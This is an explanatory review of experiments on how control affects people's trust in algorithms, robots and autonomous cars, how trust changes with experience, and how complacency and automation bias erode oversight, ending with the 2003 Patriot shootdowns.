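Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared outcome control and process control in online experiments. Their replication only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they pointed out problems with reproducibility. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced aversion, but letting them change its inputs did not. Combining outcome and process control worked no better than either alone. Choosing an algorithm doesn't let a person correct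 a particular bad forecast, so people seem to value control for reasons besides fixing errors. Participants may also have thought they had picked the better algorithm.

People may want control only because they can't see how the system reaches its answers. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 participants who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and time of day. Half saw graphs of how the model used each piece of information, such as how predicted demand changed with temperature. Separately, the researchers varied whether people could adjust the model's predictions.

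Control again increased use of the model, with 73.9% of people choosing it when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes and 51.1% when they couldn't. The graphs made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without them. This is weak evidence that transparency doesn't matter, since participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and some may have paid little attention. The study does show that control can increase use of a model whether or not people have seen how it works.

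Bohlen and colleagues also found that 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its predictions. So the belief that one can improve on a system is sometimes correct, but it was wrong for most participants. The model was off by about 80 bikes, while even people who could adjust it freely were off by 100 on average. The experiment measured choices and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people who chose the model also trusted it more.

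### Robots that people can stop or steer

Robotics researchers have asked about trust directly, but with far fewer participants. In *Do it my way!*, Kapoor, Chu and Chen (2023) recruited 17 people, mostly software engineers, to work with a simulated robot arm that carried a spoon of food to a person's mouth. In one version, participants could not intervene. In another, they could press one key to make the arm retract and another to let it resume. In the third, they could also move the arm in six directions while it was stopped.

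Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.37 with no control, 3.30 with the stop key and 3.47 with fine control. Comfort rose from 1.83 to 3.20 and then to 3.43. Most of the gain came with the stop key, much as a limit of 2 percentiles worked about as well as a limit of 10. But the analysis covers only 15 people, and Kapoor and colleagues call their sample too small for conclusive statistics. Each participant tried all three versions, so many could probably guess what the researchers were comparing. Participants also faced no risk of being hurt by the spoon.

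An experiment at the University of Melbourne seems to point the other way. In Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, 24 people used a handle to guide a real robot arm in the next room along a curving path, which they saw on a screen. A computer blended their movements with the robot's own:

*u* = *γ* × *r* + (1 − *γ*) × *h*

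Here *h* is the position given by the person's hand, *r* is the position given by the robot's controller, *u* is the position sent to the arm, and *γ* is the robot's share of control. The controller's position was always correct. If a person's hand was 5 cm off the path, the position sent to the arm would be 4 cm off when *γ* was 0.2 and 1 cm off when *γ* was 0.8.

Trust was clearly higher at 0.8, when people had less control, but the average tracking error also fell, from 2.16 cm to 0.83 cm. People may have trusted the robot more because it had a larger share of control or because the arm followed the path better, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two. The choice of questions adds to the problem, because they used only the parts of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust about whether a robot is capable and reliable, the qualities most likely to be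 rated higher when the arm stays on its path.

The two experiments also gave people different kinds of control. In the feeding task, participants could press the stop key or leave the robot alone for the whole trial. In Melbourne, participants had to steer all the time, and the more control they had, the more of their own errors reached the arm. A supervisor could welcome a stop button on the delivery robot but hate having to drive it down every corridor with a joystick.

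A third experiment varied who could switch a robot between manual and autonomous driving. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people search for a victim with a simulated rescue robot. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a map and let it drive itself there. For 10 of them, only the person could switch between the two modes. For the other 10, the robot could switch too, an arrangement researchers call mixed initiative. It did so when it fell too far behind the progress its planning software predicted.

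The experiment did not find that people trust a robot more when they alone decide who drives. The first group, who had this sole control, gave slightly lower ratings than the second (4.39 out of 5 compared with 4.71), and the difference was not statistically significant. With 10 people per group, though, a standard test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Trust rose significantly over the five trials only under mixed initiative. Both groups could take over whenever they wanted, so the experiment compares sole control with shared control and doesn't show what would happen if people had no control at all.

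### Buttons in cars that need no driver

Passengers might want controls even in a fully autonomous car that doesn't need them. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) put 36 people in a virtual-reality car that drove itself. They first rode without controls. On the second ride, they had one button that made the car more cautious and another that overrode its decision to stop or go. On the third, they kept the buttons, and the car also explained its actions by voice or text.

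In Avgousti's experiment, the 17 people who spoke well of the buttons reported an average trust of 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for everyone else. Avgousti reports that the buttons increased these people's trust, but everyone filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after the third ride, so there is no rating from a ride without buttons for comparison. People who already trust the car may also be more inclined to like its buttons. Participants who were more comfortable with automation at the start reported more trust at the end.

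The participants' preferences are more informative, because each person compared all three rides. Of the 36 participants, 24 preferred the ride with only buttons to the ride with nothing, and the other 12 preferred the ride with nothing. One participant said that the option to intervene "gave me peace of mind, even though I hardly used it". Others found the buttons confusing or doubted that they had any effect. The second ride may also have made the buttons seem worse than they were, since Avgousti had asked people to press them as often as possible for practice, and too much pressing could cause a minor collision.

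In an online study for *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of situations in an autonomous car and asked what they would do, with answers ranging from letting the car continue to taking over. People who trusted the car more tended to leave more of the driving to it (correlation of 0.58). Every participant had the option to take over, so these preliminary results can't show whether having it affected trust.

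Tanevska and colleagues found that people can trust an autonomous car and still want control of it. Participants who trusted the car on a busy motorway usually trusted it on a quiet suburban street as well. But how much of the driving participants left to the car on the motorway did not predict how much they left to it on the street. In written comments, one driver accepted that the car was doing its job but would be "happier that I can take over if necessary", and another felt safe but still preferred to take over. Only 14 people left comments, so it isn't clear how common these views are.

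### Why control might matter

Control could affect trust because people like to feel in charge, because the system performs better with their help, because they expect to catch its errors, or because they share responsibility for the result.

Better performance is the most likely explanation for the higher trust in Melbourne. It can't explain the choices in the forecasting experiments, which people made before they had seen the model perform. It also doesn't fit the later drop in confidence among the people without control, whose forecasts had been slightly better.

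If people expect to catch a system's errors, control would be useful even if their opinion of the system stayed the same. Suppose the hospital supervisor believes that 2% of the robot's medicine runs fail and that each failure loses 300 minutes. She can also send a porter, who takes 5 minutes and never fails. If she can't stop the robot, she should expect to lose 0.02 × 300 = 6 minutes per run, so she sends the porter. If she can stop it after the same 1-minute check as before, which catches 90% of failures, the expected loss falls to 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 300 = 1.6 minutes, so she sends the robot.

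On this account, the quality of the control should matter a lot. If she could stop only 10% of failures, the expected loss would be 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 = 6.4 minutes, and she would go back to the porter. But the forecasting participants were about as willing to use the model with a limit of 2 percentiles as with one of 10, although the smaller limit could correct far less. Unless they badly overestimated what 2 percentiles could do, they must have valued control for some other reason too.

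A sense of control could be that reason, which would explain why a tiny adjustment was enough and why a passenger could find comfort in a button without pressing it. But none of these experiments measured how much in control people felt and then tested whether this feeling accounted for their trust. If trust depended on a sense of control, it should have fallen in Melbourne when the robot took a larger share of the steering, unless better tracking made up for the loss of control.

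Responsibility could push trust in either direction. People who have adjusted a forecast share responsibility for the error, so they may blame the model less. But responsibility can also be a burden. In the feeding simulation, participants sometimes played a caretaker watching the robot feed someone else. In that role, comfort fell when they gained fine control on top of the stop key. Some worried about hurting the other person, and felt that they would be liable if they moved the arm themselves, whereas with only the stop key the blame would fall mostly on the robot. (They also had trouble with the keys, which worked back to front from the caretaker's viewpoint.)

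Chiou and colleagues found another hint of this burden. They measured locus of control, a personality trait that describes how much people believe events depend on their own actions. When only the person could switch the rescue robot's mode, those who held this belief more strongly had less trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.67). Under mixed initiative there was no significant correlation. The researchers suggest that such people feel solely responsible and so hesitate to hand over the task. This is plausible, but the evidence is one of many correlations they checked, in a sample of 10 people.

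### How an experiment could separate the explanations

An experiment would have to vary people's control over the robot without also changing its performance. In the design below, each participant would supervise 40 simulated deliveries. In the first three groups, the robot would fail on 4 of these unless stopped, and a typical participant with a working stop button would prevent 3 of the failures.

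| Group | What participants can do | Failures they see |
|---|---|---|
| A | Watch | 4 |
| B | Pause the robot, knowing that a pause can't prevent a failure | 4 |
| C | Stop the robot in time to prevent a failure | About 1 |
| D | Watch a better robot | As many as in group C |

If group B trusted the robot more than group A, the likely cause would be a sense of control, since B's button has no effect on the results. A difference between A and D would show the effect of better performance. Groups C and D would see equally good results, so if C reported more trust than D, performance couldn't be the reason. If the gap between C and D were also larger than the gap between B and A, the ability to catch errors would probably explain the extra trust.

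To test the effect of responsibility, the researchers could tell half of each group that failed deliveries will reduce their own pay, and the other half that the hospital will bear the cost. This would also give the first half more money to lose. To keep the stakes equal, the second half could risk the same amount in a random draw unrelated to the robot.

The questions would have to measure trust in the robot separately from trust in the person who can override it. Participants could estimate how many of the next 40 deliveries would fail with them in charge, and how many would fail if the robot worked alone. They should answer both before the first delivery and after the last, because having control might change their expectations before they see the robot work. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need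 about 64 people in each, far more than in any of the robot experiments above.

Finally, the researchers would take the buttons away and let everyone choose between sending the robot and sending a slower porter. Groups A, B and C would have supervised the same robot, which fails on 4 deliveries in 40 when nobody stops it. If group C sent it more often than group A and expected fewer failures, having the button would have made people trust the robot itself more. If group A's estimate was accurate, group C's extra trust would be overtrust.

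## How does a supervisor's trust change with experience?

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes with use comes from experiments that John Lee, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray published in the 1990s. Participants ran a simulated milk plant, chose between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust in the automation as they went.

### Running the milk plant

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) repeats Muir and Moray's experiment with a rebuilt plant. Operators tried to pasteurize as much milk as possible. Milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater, and a valve then sorted it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C went to the output vat, colder milk went back for another pass, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators could let the pump set its own flow rate or type one in.

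*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. The operators completed 10 training trials and 50 more over three days, rating their trust after each one. Lee and Moray made a pump respond inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

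John Lee found in his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that a pump fault affected operators' trust for several trials. If the fault continued, trust began to recover but stayed below its earlier level. Operators may have learned to allow for the fault. Similarly, a supervisor could regain some trust in a delivery robot once she learns that it always stops a metre short of the laboratory door.

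In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. By this account, a robot that scrapes a door frame would lose some of its supervisor's trust even if it delivered the sample intact and on time.

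Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. A supervisor who sees the robot misjudge a doorway might start to doubt how it handles lifts, without doubting the hospital's automatic medicine cabinet. It is less clear what she should conclude about nine other robots that run the same software. They probably all have the same fault if it is a software error, but a bent sensor would affect only the first robot.

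Later work suggests that faults do less damage to trust. In Jieun Lee's first replication, with 12 male students, and a second with engineering students, faults in the plant had relatively small effects on trust, which recovered when the machine then worked without error. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) found that trust in an automated car kept growing as the car drove without error. A request for the driver to take over reduced trust only briefly.

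Jieun Lee also failed to reproduce one of Muir and Moray's best-known results, about what trust is based on at different stages. Muir had expected operators to judge a machine first by its predictability (whether it acts consistently), then by its dependability (whether they can rely on it as a whole), and finally by faith that it will cope with situations they haven't yet seen. She and Moray found roughly the reverse, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. In the replications, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Jieun Lee's participants used automatic control more than the original operators did, so familiarity with automation may explain some of the difference. The first replication had only 12 participants, so it would be unwise to conclude that dependability is always the best predictor.

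### Trust compared with self-confidence

Even when an operator distrusts the automation, taking over helps only if the operator can do better than the machine. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control as well as how much they trusted the automation. Operators tended to use the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher.

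Suppose two supervisors both rate their trust in the robot at 5 out of 10 as it approaches a crowded lift. One has driven it by joystick for years and rates her own ability at 7. The other has a new joystick with a half-second delay and rates his ability at 3. The rule predicts that she will take over and he will let the robot continue. It also predicts that she will stop taking over if someone gives her the slow joystick, even if her trust in the robot stays the same.

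A statistical model in John Lee's thesis accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in people's use of the three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit, but it isn't due only to the difference between trust and self-confidence. The model also tracked each person over time and included individual biases, meaning a person's steady preference for automatic or manual control. In a further experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. So some operators would have leaned towards manual control even when they gave the same ratings of trust and self-confidence as someone who preferred the automation.

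The comparison can also lead to bad decisions if people misjudge themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than others, and too little for the best results. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate but didn't reliably improve their use of the advice. People who had underestimated themselves used the AI less appropriately after the tutorial and did worse. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done may have given these people the illusion that they were better than the AI.

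So correcting a supervisor's opinion of the robot may not be enough. She also needs an accurate idea of how well she would drive it herself, and she won't get one if she never takes the joystick.

### How one success or failure changes trust

Yang and colleagues note that most researchers measure trust only once, at the end of an experiment. To see how trust changes from one event to the next, they showed 75 people 150 pictures and later asked them to pick out the familiar picture in each of 40 pairs. Participants chose first on their own, then saw a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often.

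| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Person's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. When a person was right both before and after seeing the recommendation, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a right one raised it by 1.2. Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry, but with only one or two failures, which might have stood out because they were rare. Here the aid failed up to 12 times in 40, and the asymmetry remained.

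Trust also fell more after a failure when the person's final choice was wrong (−5.0) than when it was right (−3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid had made the same error in both cases. But there were only two pictures to choose from, so a person who started right and ended wrong must have followed the aid's bad advice, while a person who ended right must have ignored it. The larger drop could therefore be a reaction to being misled as well as to the bad result. For a supervisor, this would be the difference between approving a robot's plan to use a lift that turns out to be broken and overruling the plan, then finding out later that the lift was broken.

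Trust in the aid rose more when it was right after the person had been wrong (+1.9) than after the person had been right (+1.2). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect, since people seem to judge the aid against their own performance. The matching difference for failures (−5.0 compared with −4.2) was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, trust and self-confidence are less separate than the rule about taking over implies. A supervisor who drives poorly might give the robot more credit for getting through a narrow doorway than an expert would, so her lack of skill would both lower her self-confidence and raise her trust.

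### How much depends on the robot and how much on the person

The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed after a single success or failure. It affected trust by changing how many failures people saw. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 with the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 at 80% and 81.6 at 90%. Participants weren't asked to rate how often the aid was right, so scores below its actual reliability don't show undertrust.

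People's general tendency to trust machines, measured beforehand, also predicted their trust at the end. A 10-point increase in this tendency was associated with about 4.5 more points of trust, compared with about 13 for a 10-percentage-point increase in the aid's reliability. Like reliability, this tendency had no significant effect on the size of individual changes in trust.

Rezaei Khavas reports a similar order from a larger comparison, a meta-analysis in which Hancock and colleagues combined the results of many studies of what affects trust in robots. Factors related to the robot, such as how well it performs, had the greatest effect, followed by those related to the task and surroundings, and then those related to the person.

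The ranking doesn't mean that people are much alike. Experimenters can compare a robot that always works with one that fails every other time, but they have to accept whoever volunteers, often students with similar backgrounds. Robot factors then look large partly because the researchers made the robots so different. In a hospital with 20 identical robots and supervisors from several professions, the staff vary more than the robots, so differences between supervisors might account for more of the variation in trust there.

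### A simple rule for updating trust

Researchers have turned these findings into formulas that predict how trust will change. The following rule is invented for illustration. It gives a supervisor's trust in the delivery robot a value *T* between 0 and 1. After each successful trip, her trust becomes

*T* + 0.05 × (1 − *T*),

which moves it 5% of the way to complete trust. After each failure, it becomes 0.8 × *T*, a loss of one-fifth.

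If a supervisor's trust starts at 0.60, the first success raises it to 0.62 and the second to 0.64. Each success adds less than the one before because her trust is closer to the maximum of 1, and after nine successes it reaches 0.75. One failure then takes it back to 0.60. In the experiment with pictures, a failure lowered trust only about as much as three successes raised it.

The order of events matters under this rule. If the robot fails on the first of ten trips, the supervisor's trust drops to 0.48 and then climbs to 0.67. If it fails on the last trip, her trust ends at 0.60. A researcher who measured trust only after the tenth trip would conclude that the late failure lowered trust more. But the supervisor's average trust over the ten trips would be 0.58 with the early failure and 0.68 with the late one, because she would trust the robot less for most of the session if it failed early.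 Jieun Lee cites an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which errors soon after people began to work with an automated aid lowered both their trust in it and their use of it.

Under this rule, her trust settles in the long run around an average where gains and losses balance. That average is about 0.69 for a robot that succeeds on 90% of its trips and about 0.96 for one that succeeds on 99%. If she intends her trust to estimate how often the robot succeeds, the average will always be too low, because the rule counts failures more heavily than successes.

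### Bayesian and beta models

A Bayesian model treats trust as a belief about the robot's reliability and uses the rules of probability to revise that belief. In the simplest version, the supervisor starts as though she had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Each new success adds 1 to *a*, each new failure adds 1 to *b*, and her estimate of the robot's reliability is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

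With *a* at 6 and *b* at 4, her estimate is 0.60. Nine successes raise *a* to 15 and her estimate to 15 ÷ 19, or 0.79. A failure then raises *b* to 5 and lowers her estimate to 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Her final estimate would be the same if the failure came first, because it depends only on the totals. The totals also define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each level of reliability is. The curve gets narrower as the totals grow, so the model represents how sure she is as well as what she expects.

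This version describes someone who weighs successes and failures equally, but the people in the experiments didn't. If a failure instead added 6 to *b*, one failure after the nine successes would lower her estimate to 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60, the same as under the invented rule.

The two approaches still differ once she has seen many trips. If she starts with *a* at 150 and *b* at 40, her estimate is again 0.79, but the heavily weighted failure now lowers it only to 150 ÷ 196, or 0.77. Under the invented rule, a failure removes one-fifth of her trust however many trips she has seen.

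Yang and her collaborators model a person's trust at any moment as a beta distribution. The model reflects three patterns in their data: trust rises after successes and falls after failures, failures affect it more than successes do, and an average person's trust stabilizes with repeated use of the same automation. They report that the model predicts trust more accurately than earlier ones.

It makes sense for a supervisor's trust to settle as long as the robot stays the same. But if a sensor begins to fail after 1,000 good trips, a supervisor who gives every trip the same weight will take a long time to notice. One who gives more weight to recent trips will notice sooner, but she will also overreact when a sound robot fails once. Which approach is better depends on how often robots change, for instance through wear or software updates.

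### A model that treats good and bad spells differently

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) say in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* that models based on probability can make it hard to see how one variable affects another. They wanted a model that was easier to interpret but still accounted for people responding differently to good and bad performance. They used a switched linear model, which has one simple equation for when the robots are doing well and another for when they are doing badly.

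In one experiment, 51 people each supervised a simulated group of robots as it searched a square 50 km wide for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring, and the supervisor could set its radius from 1 to 10 km. A wider ring covered ground faster but was worse at detecting survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems for points, so they couldn't give the robots all their attention.

Before each session, participants filled in a 14-question version of Schaefer's trust scale. During the session, they reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and each change counted as 5 percentage points. If they went 45 seconds without reporting, the simulation paused and prompted them for a report.

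The model predicts trust at the next step as

next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × *P* + *G*.

*A* is the share of current trust that carries over, *B* is how strongly trust responds to performance, and *G* is a constant drift. *P* compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on the search so far, so it is positive when things are going better than before and negative when they are going worse. *A*, *B* and *G* have one set of values when *P* is negative and another when it is zero or more. (Other settings keep the predictions between 0 and 100%.)

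The system also used event-triggered sampling, sending a new reading only when a value had changed by more than a set amount. It did this for both the share of survivors found and the supervisor's changes to the ring. Similarly, a hospital robot could send an update when it fell two minutes behind schedule instead of once a second. This reduces communication, but the supervisor then learns about the robot mostly when something has changed.

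Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and used the second to test its predictions. Using two earlier values of trust worked about as well as using only the latest one. They then grouped people by how much of their trust carried over in good and bad spells. In the largest group, with 59.2% of people, this differed little between good and bad spells, but trust responded about 2.7 times as strongly to performance in bad spells as in good ones. Another 32.6% lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and about 8% did the opposite. These percentages fit a total of 49 people better than 51, and a total of 49 would put only four people in the smallest group.

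Oddly, the fitted *B* for the quick-to-lose group is negative in both good and bad spells, so within either kind of spell, better performance slightly lowers predicted trust. Perhaps these supervisors were reacting to something the performance measure missed, such as how the ring moved. The negative *B* makes it hard to read this group's equation as a description of how people learn from good and bad results.

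Williams and colleagues compared the models' accuracy by each model's largest error for any one person, measured as the mean squared error over the session. The group models had lower maximum errors than a single model for everyone. For the two smaller groups, the maximum was even lower than for models fitted to individuals. The researchers think the individual models had learned quirks of one session that didn't recur in the next. But a maximum taken over four people will usually be lower than one taken over about 50, even if the models are equally good. Comparing both models on the same people would be fairer.

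A robot could use an estimate of its supervisor's trust to choose how to behave, but the estimate would need to be based on what the supervisor had seen. Suppose the robot under the invented rule completes nine trips while she watches, then fails on the tenth while she is looking at another camera feed. A model based on the robot's log would put her trust at 0.60, but it is still 0.75 because she didn't see the failure.

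### What a supervisor learns when she doesn't look

A supervisor who doesn't watch a robot's trip learns nothing from it unless someone tells her how it went. People are more likely to report failures than successes, and they report some failures more often than others. The laboratory will phone about a missing sample, but a patient who had to step out of the robot's way quickly may never report it.

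Suppose the robot fails on 4 of every 100 trips, and the supervisor watches 20 of those 100, picked at random. On average she sees 0.8 failures, and the laboratory reports about half of the other 3.2 to her by phone, so she knows of 2.4. If she assumes that the trips she heard nothing about went well, she will estimate a failure rate of 2.4% and trust the robot too much. If she counts only the trips whose outcome she knows, she will estimate 11% (2.4 failures in 21.6 trips) and trust it too little. To get the right rate on average, she has to ignore the phone calls and count only the 20 trips she watched.

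A conscientious supervisor will probably watch trips through crowded corridors rather than choose 20 trips at random. If 20 trips pass through crowded corridors and fail 12% of the time, and the other 80 fail 2% of the time, the overall failure rate is still 4%. Watching those 20 is a good use of her time, but it could leave her believing that the robot fails three times as often as it does.

Muir and Moray's operators also monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so overtrust can hide the evidence against it.

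### What an early takeover hides

A supervisor who takes over prevents some failures, but she can't see what the robot would have done without her. If she drives it around a bed, for example, no one can be sure whether it would have found its own way. In the experiment with pictures, by contrast, participants always saw the aid's recommendation and could work out whether it had been right, even if they had ignored it.

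Suppose the supervisor now watches all 100 trips and takes over on 10 of them, each time because the robot hesitates. It would have failed on 3 of those 10 and recovered on the other 7. It also fails once without hesitating, too quickly for her to stop it. Without her takeovers, it would have failed on 4 trips in total. Her conclusion depends on how she counts the takeovers.

| How she counts the 10 takeovers | Failure rate she infers | Her trust in the robot alone |
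|---|---|---|
| As failures she prevented | 11 in 100 (11%) | Too low |
| As successful deliveries | 1 in 100 (1%) | Too high |
| She leaves them out | 1 in 90 (1.1%) | Too high |

Leaving out the trips on which the supervisor took over removes those on which the robot was most likely to fail. Counting them as successes gives the correct failure rate for the robot and supervisor together, but not for a robot that works unsupervised at night.

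The search experiment had a related problem because participants affected the robots' performance when they changed the size of the ring. Someone who set it too wide would miss survivors and might trust the robots less because of a choice that was partly their own.

Taking over can also keep distrust going indefinitely. If a supervisor believes that the robot can't get past beds, she will take the joystick whenever she sees one, and she would never find out if a software update solved the problem. Operators in the milk plant who distrusted an automatic controller tended to run the plant by hand, so they could not see it succeed during that time. Muir and Moray observed a close relationship between trust and use, and each may therefore influence the other, since avoiding the automation can preserve the distrust that led people to avoid it.

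Too much trust can also last a long time, but it is more likely to be corrected, because failures continue to happen and the supervisor will learn of some of them. In a hospital, though, the first failure she hears about may be one that has already injured a patient, such as a fall that broke a hip.

The supervisor could get better evidence by watching some trips at random. Where a failure would do no harm, such as in an empty corridor at night, she could also let the robot try before she steps in. When she takes over without letting it try, the robot's software could record what it was about to do, and engineers could replay the situation in a simulator.

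Even with random checks, a supervisor may need many trips to see a failure. If the robot fails on 4% of its trips, she has to watch 74 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If she watches one trip in ten, that takes 740 trips. If the robot fails on 1% of its trips, she has to watch 299, which takes almost 3,000 trips at the same rate of checking.

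## What happens to oversight as trust grows?

Supervisors often check a robot less as they come to trust it. If they cut back too far, they can miss more failures than they did before the robot improved.

Suppose the delivery robot fails on 5% of its trips. Its supervisor checks every trip and catches 90% of the failures in time, so 0.5% of trips go wrong. Engineers then fix several faults, and the robot fails on only 2% of trips. After a few good weeks, the supervisor trusts it more and checks one trip in five. She still catches 90% of the failures on the trips she checks, but she has no chance of catching the others. The share of trips that go wrong is now

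0.02 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.0164, or 1.64%.

The robot fails less than half as often as before, but more than three times as many failures go undetected. To keep undetected failures at 0.5% of trips, she would have to check five out of every six. If she kept checking one in five, the robot would have to improve to a failure rate of about 0.6% to meet the same target.

She is unlikely to notice the problem from her own experience. She caught 4.5 failures per 100 trips when she checked everything, and now she catches 0.36. If she judges the robot by how many failures she catches, it seems more than 12 times as reliable as before, although it is only 2.5 times as reliable. That could raise her trust further and lead her to check even less. The cycle may stop if someone else tells her about a failure, as when the laboratory phones about a missing sample.

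Checking a robot less is sometimes reasonable. At a failure rate of 2%, a 1-minute check is worth making for medicines but not for linen, where a failure wastes much less time. Complacency means checking less than the robot's reliability and the stakes justify, so stopping the medicine checks would be complacent, but stopping the linen checks would not.

### Why people miss the failures of reliable machines

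Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, but then ask the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People find it very hard to watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour, and their skills fade when they don't use them. The operator may therefore be out of practice when the machine fails, which is likely to happen in the most difficult conditions.

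*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A supervisor who has to watch six robots and answer the phone will probably look away from the robot that never seems to fail, though she might keep watching it if it were her only task.

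Parasuraman and Manzey also reviewed automation bias, which leads to errors of omission and commission. A supervisor makes an error of omission if the robot doesn't warn her about a patient behind a bed and she doesn't look for one. She makes an error of commission if she approves a route through the service lift even though the camera shows an "out of order" sign. They found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

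Very reliable machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A robot that sometimes makes obvious mistakes may keep its supervisor alert.

### What people lose when a machine does more

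A supervisor who stops watching can also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If the robot gets stuck, she may take the joystick without knowing which corridor the robot is in or why it stopped.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when a machine does more of a task or takes on its later steps. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that identifies a specific critical situation is more automated than a general alarm, and one that also advises a response is more automated still.

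The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A positive correlation means the outcome tended to increase with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Average correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people reported it | −0.24 | 12 |

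More automation usually helped while it worked, but people who had relied on more of it tended to do worse when they suddenly had to manage without it. The results for situation awareness were less consistent. With more automation, five experiments found a possible loss of awareness, four found no effect, and two found a gain.

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only supplied information with machines that also helped choose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that a supervisor who picks the detour herself will be better prepared to take over than one who only approves the robot's choice. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

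In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber found that people benefited most from automating a different part of the task, carrying out the actions, but only under normal conditions. When the machine failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice of action went with lower workload and higher situation awareness, although across the meta-analysis, situation awareness tended to fall as the degree of automation rose.

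The evidence from driving is also mixed, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some of the studies they cite found a marked increase in glances away from the road when a car did part of the driving.

The 18 experiments varied how much a machine did, not how much people trusted it. They show what can happen when people are less involved, whether because they trust the machine or because a designer gave them less to do. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A hospital with lifts, visitors and 20 robots may be more like those workplaces than like a student's task on a screen.

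### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire on them with little human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognizing threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

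Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that Patriot operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

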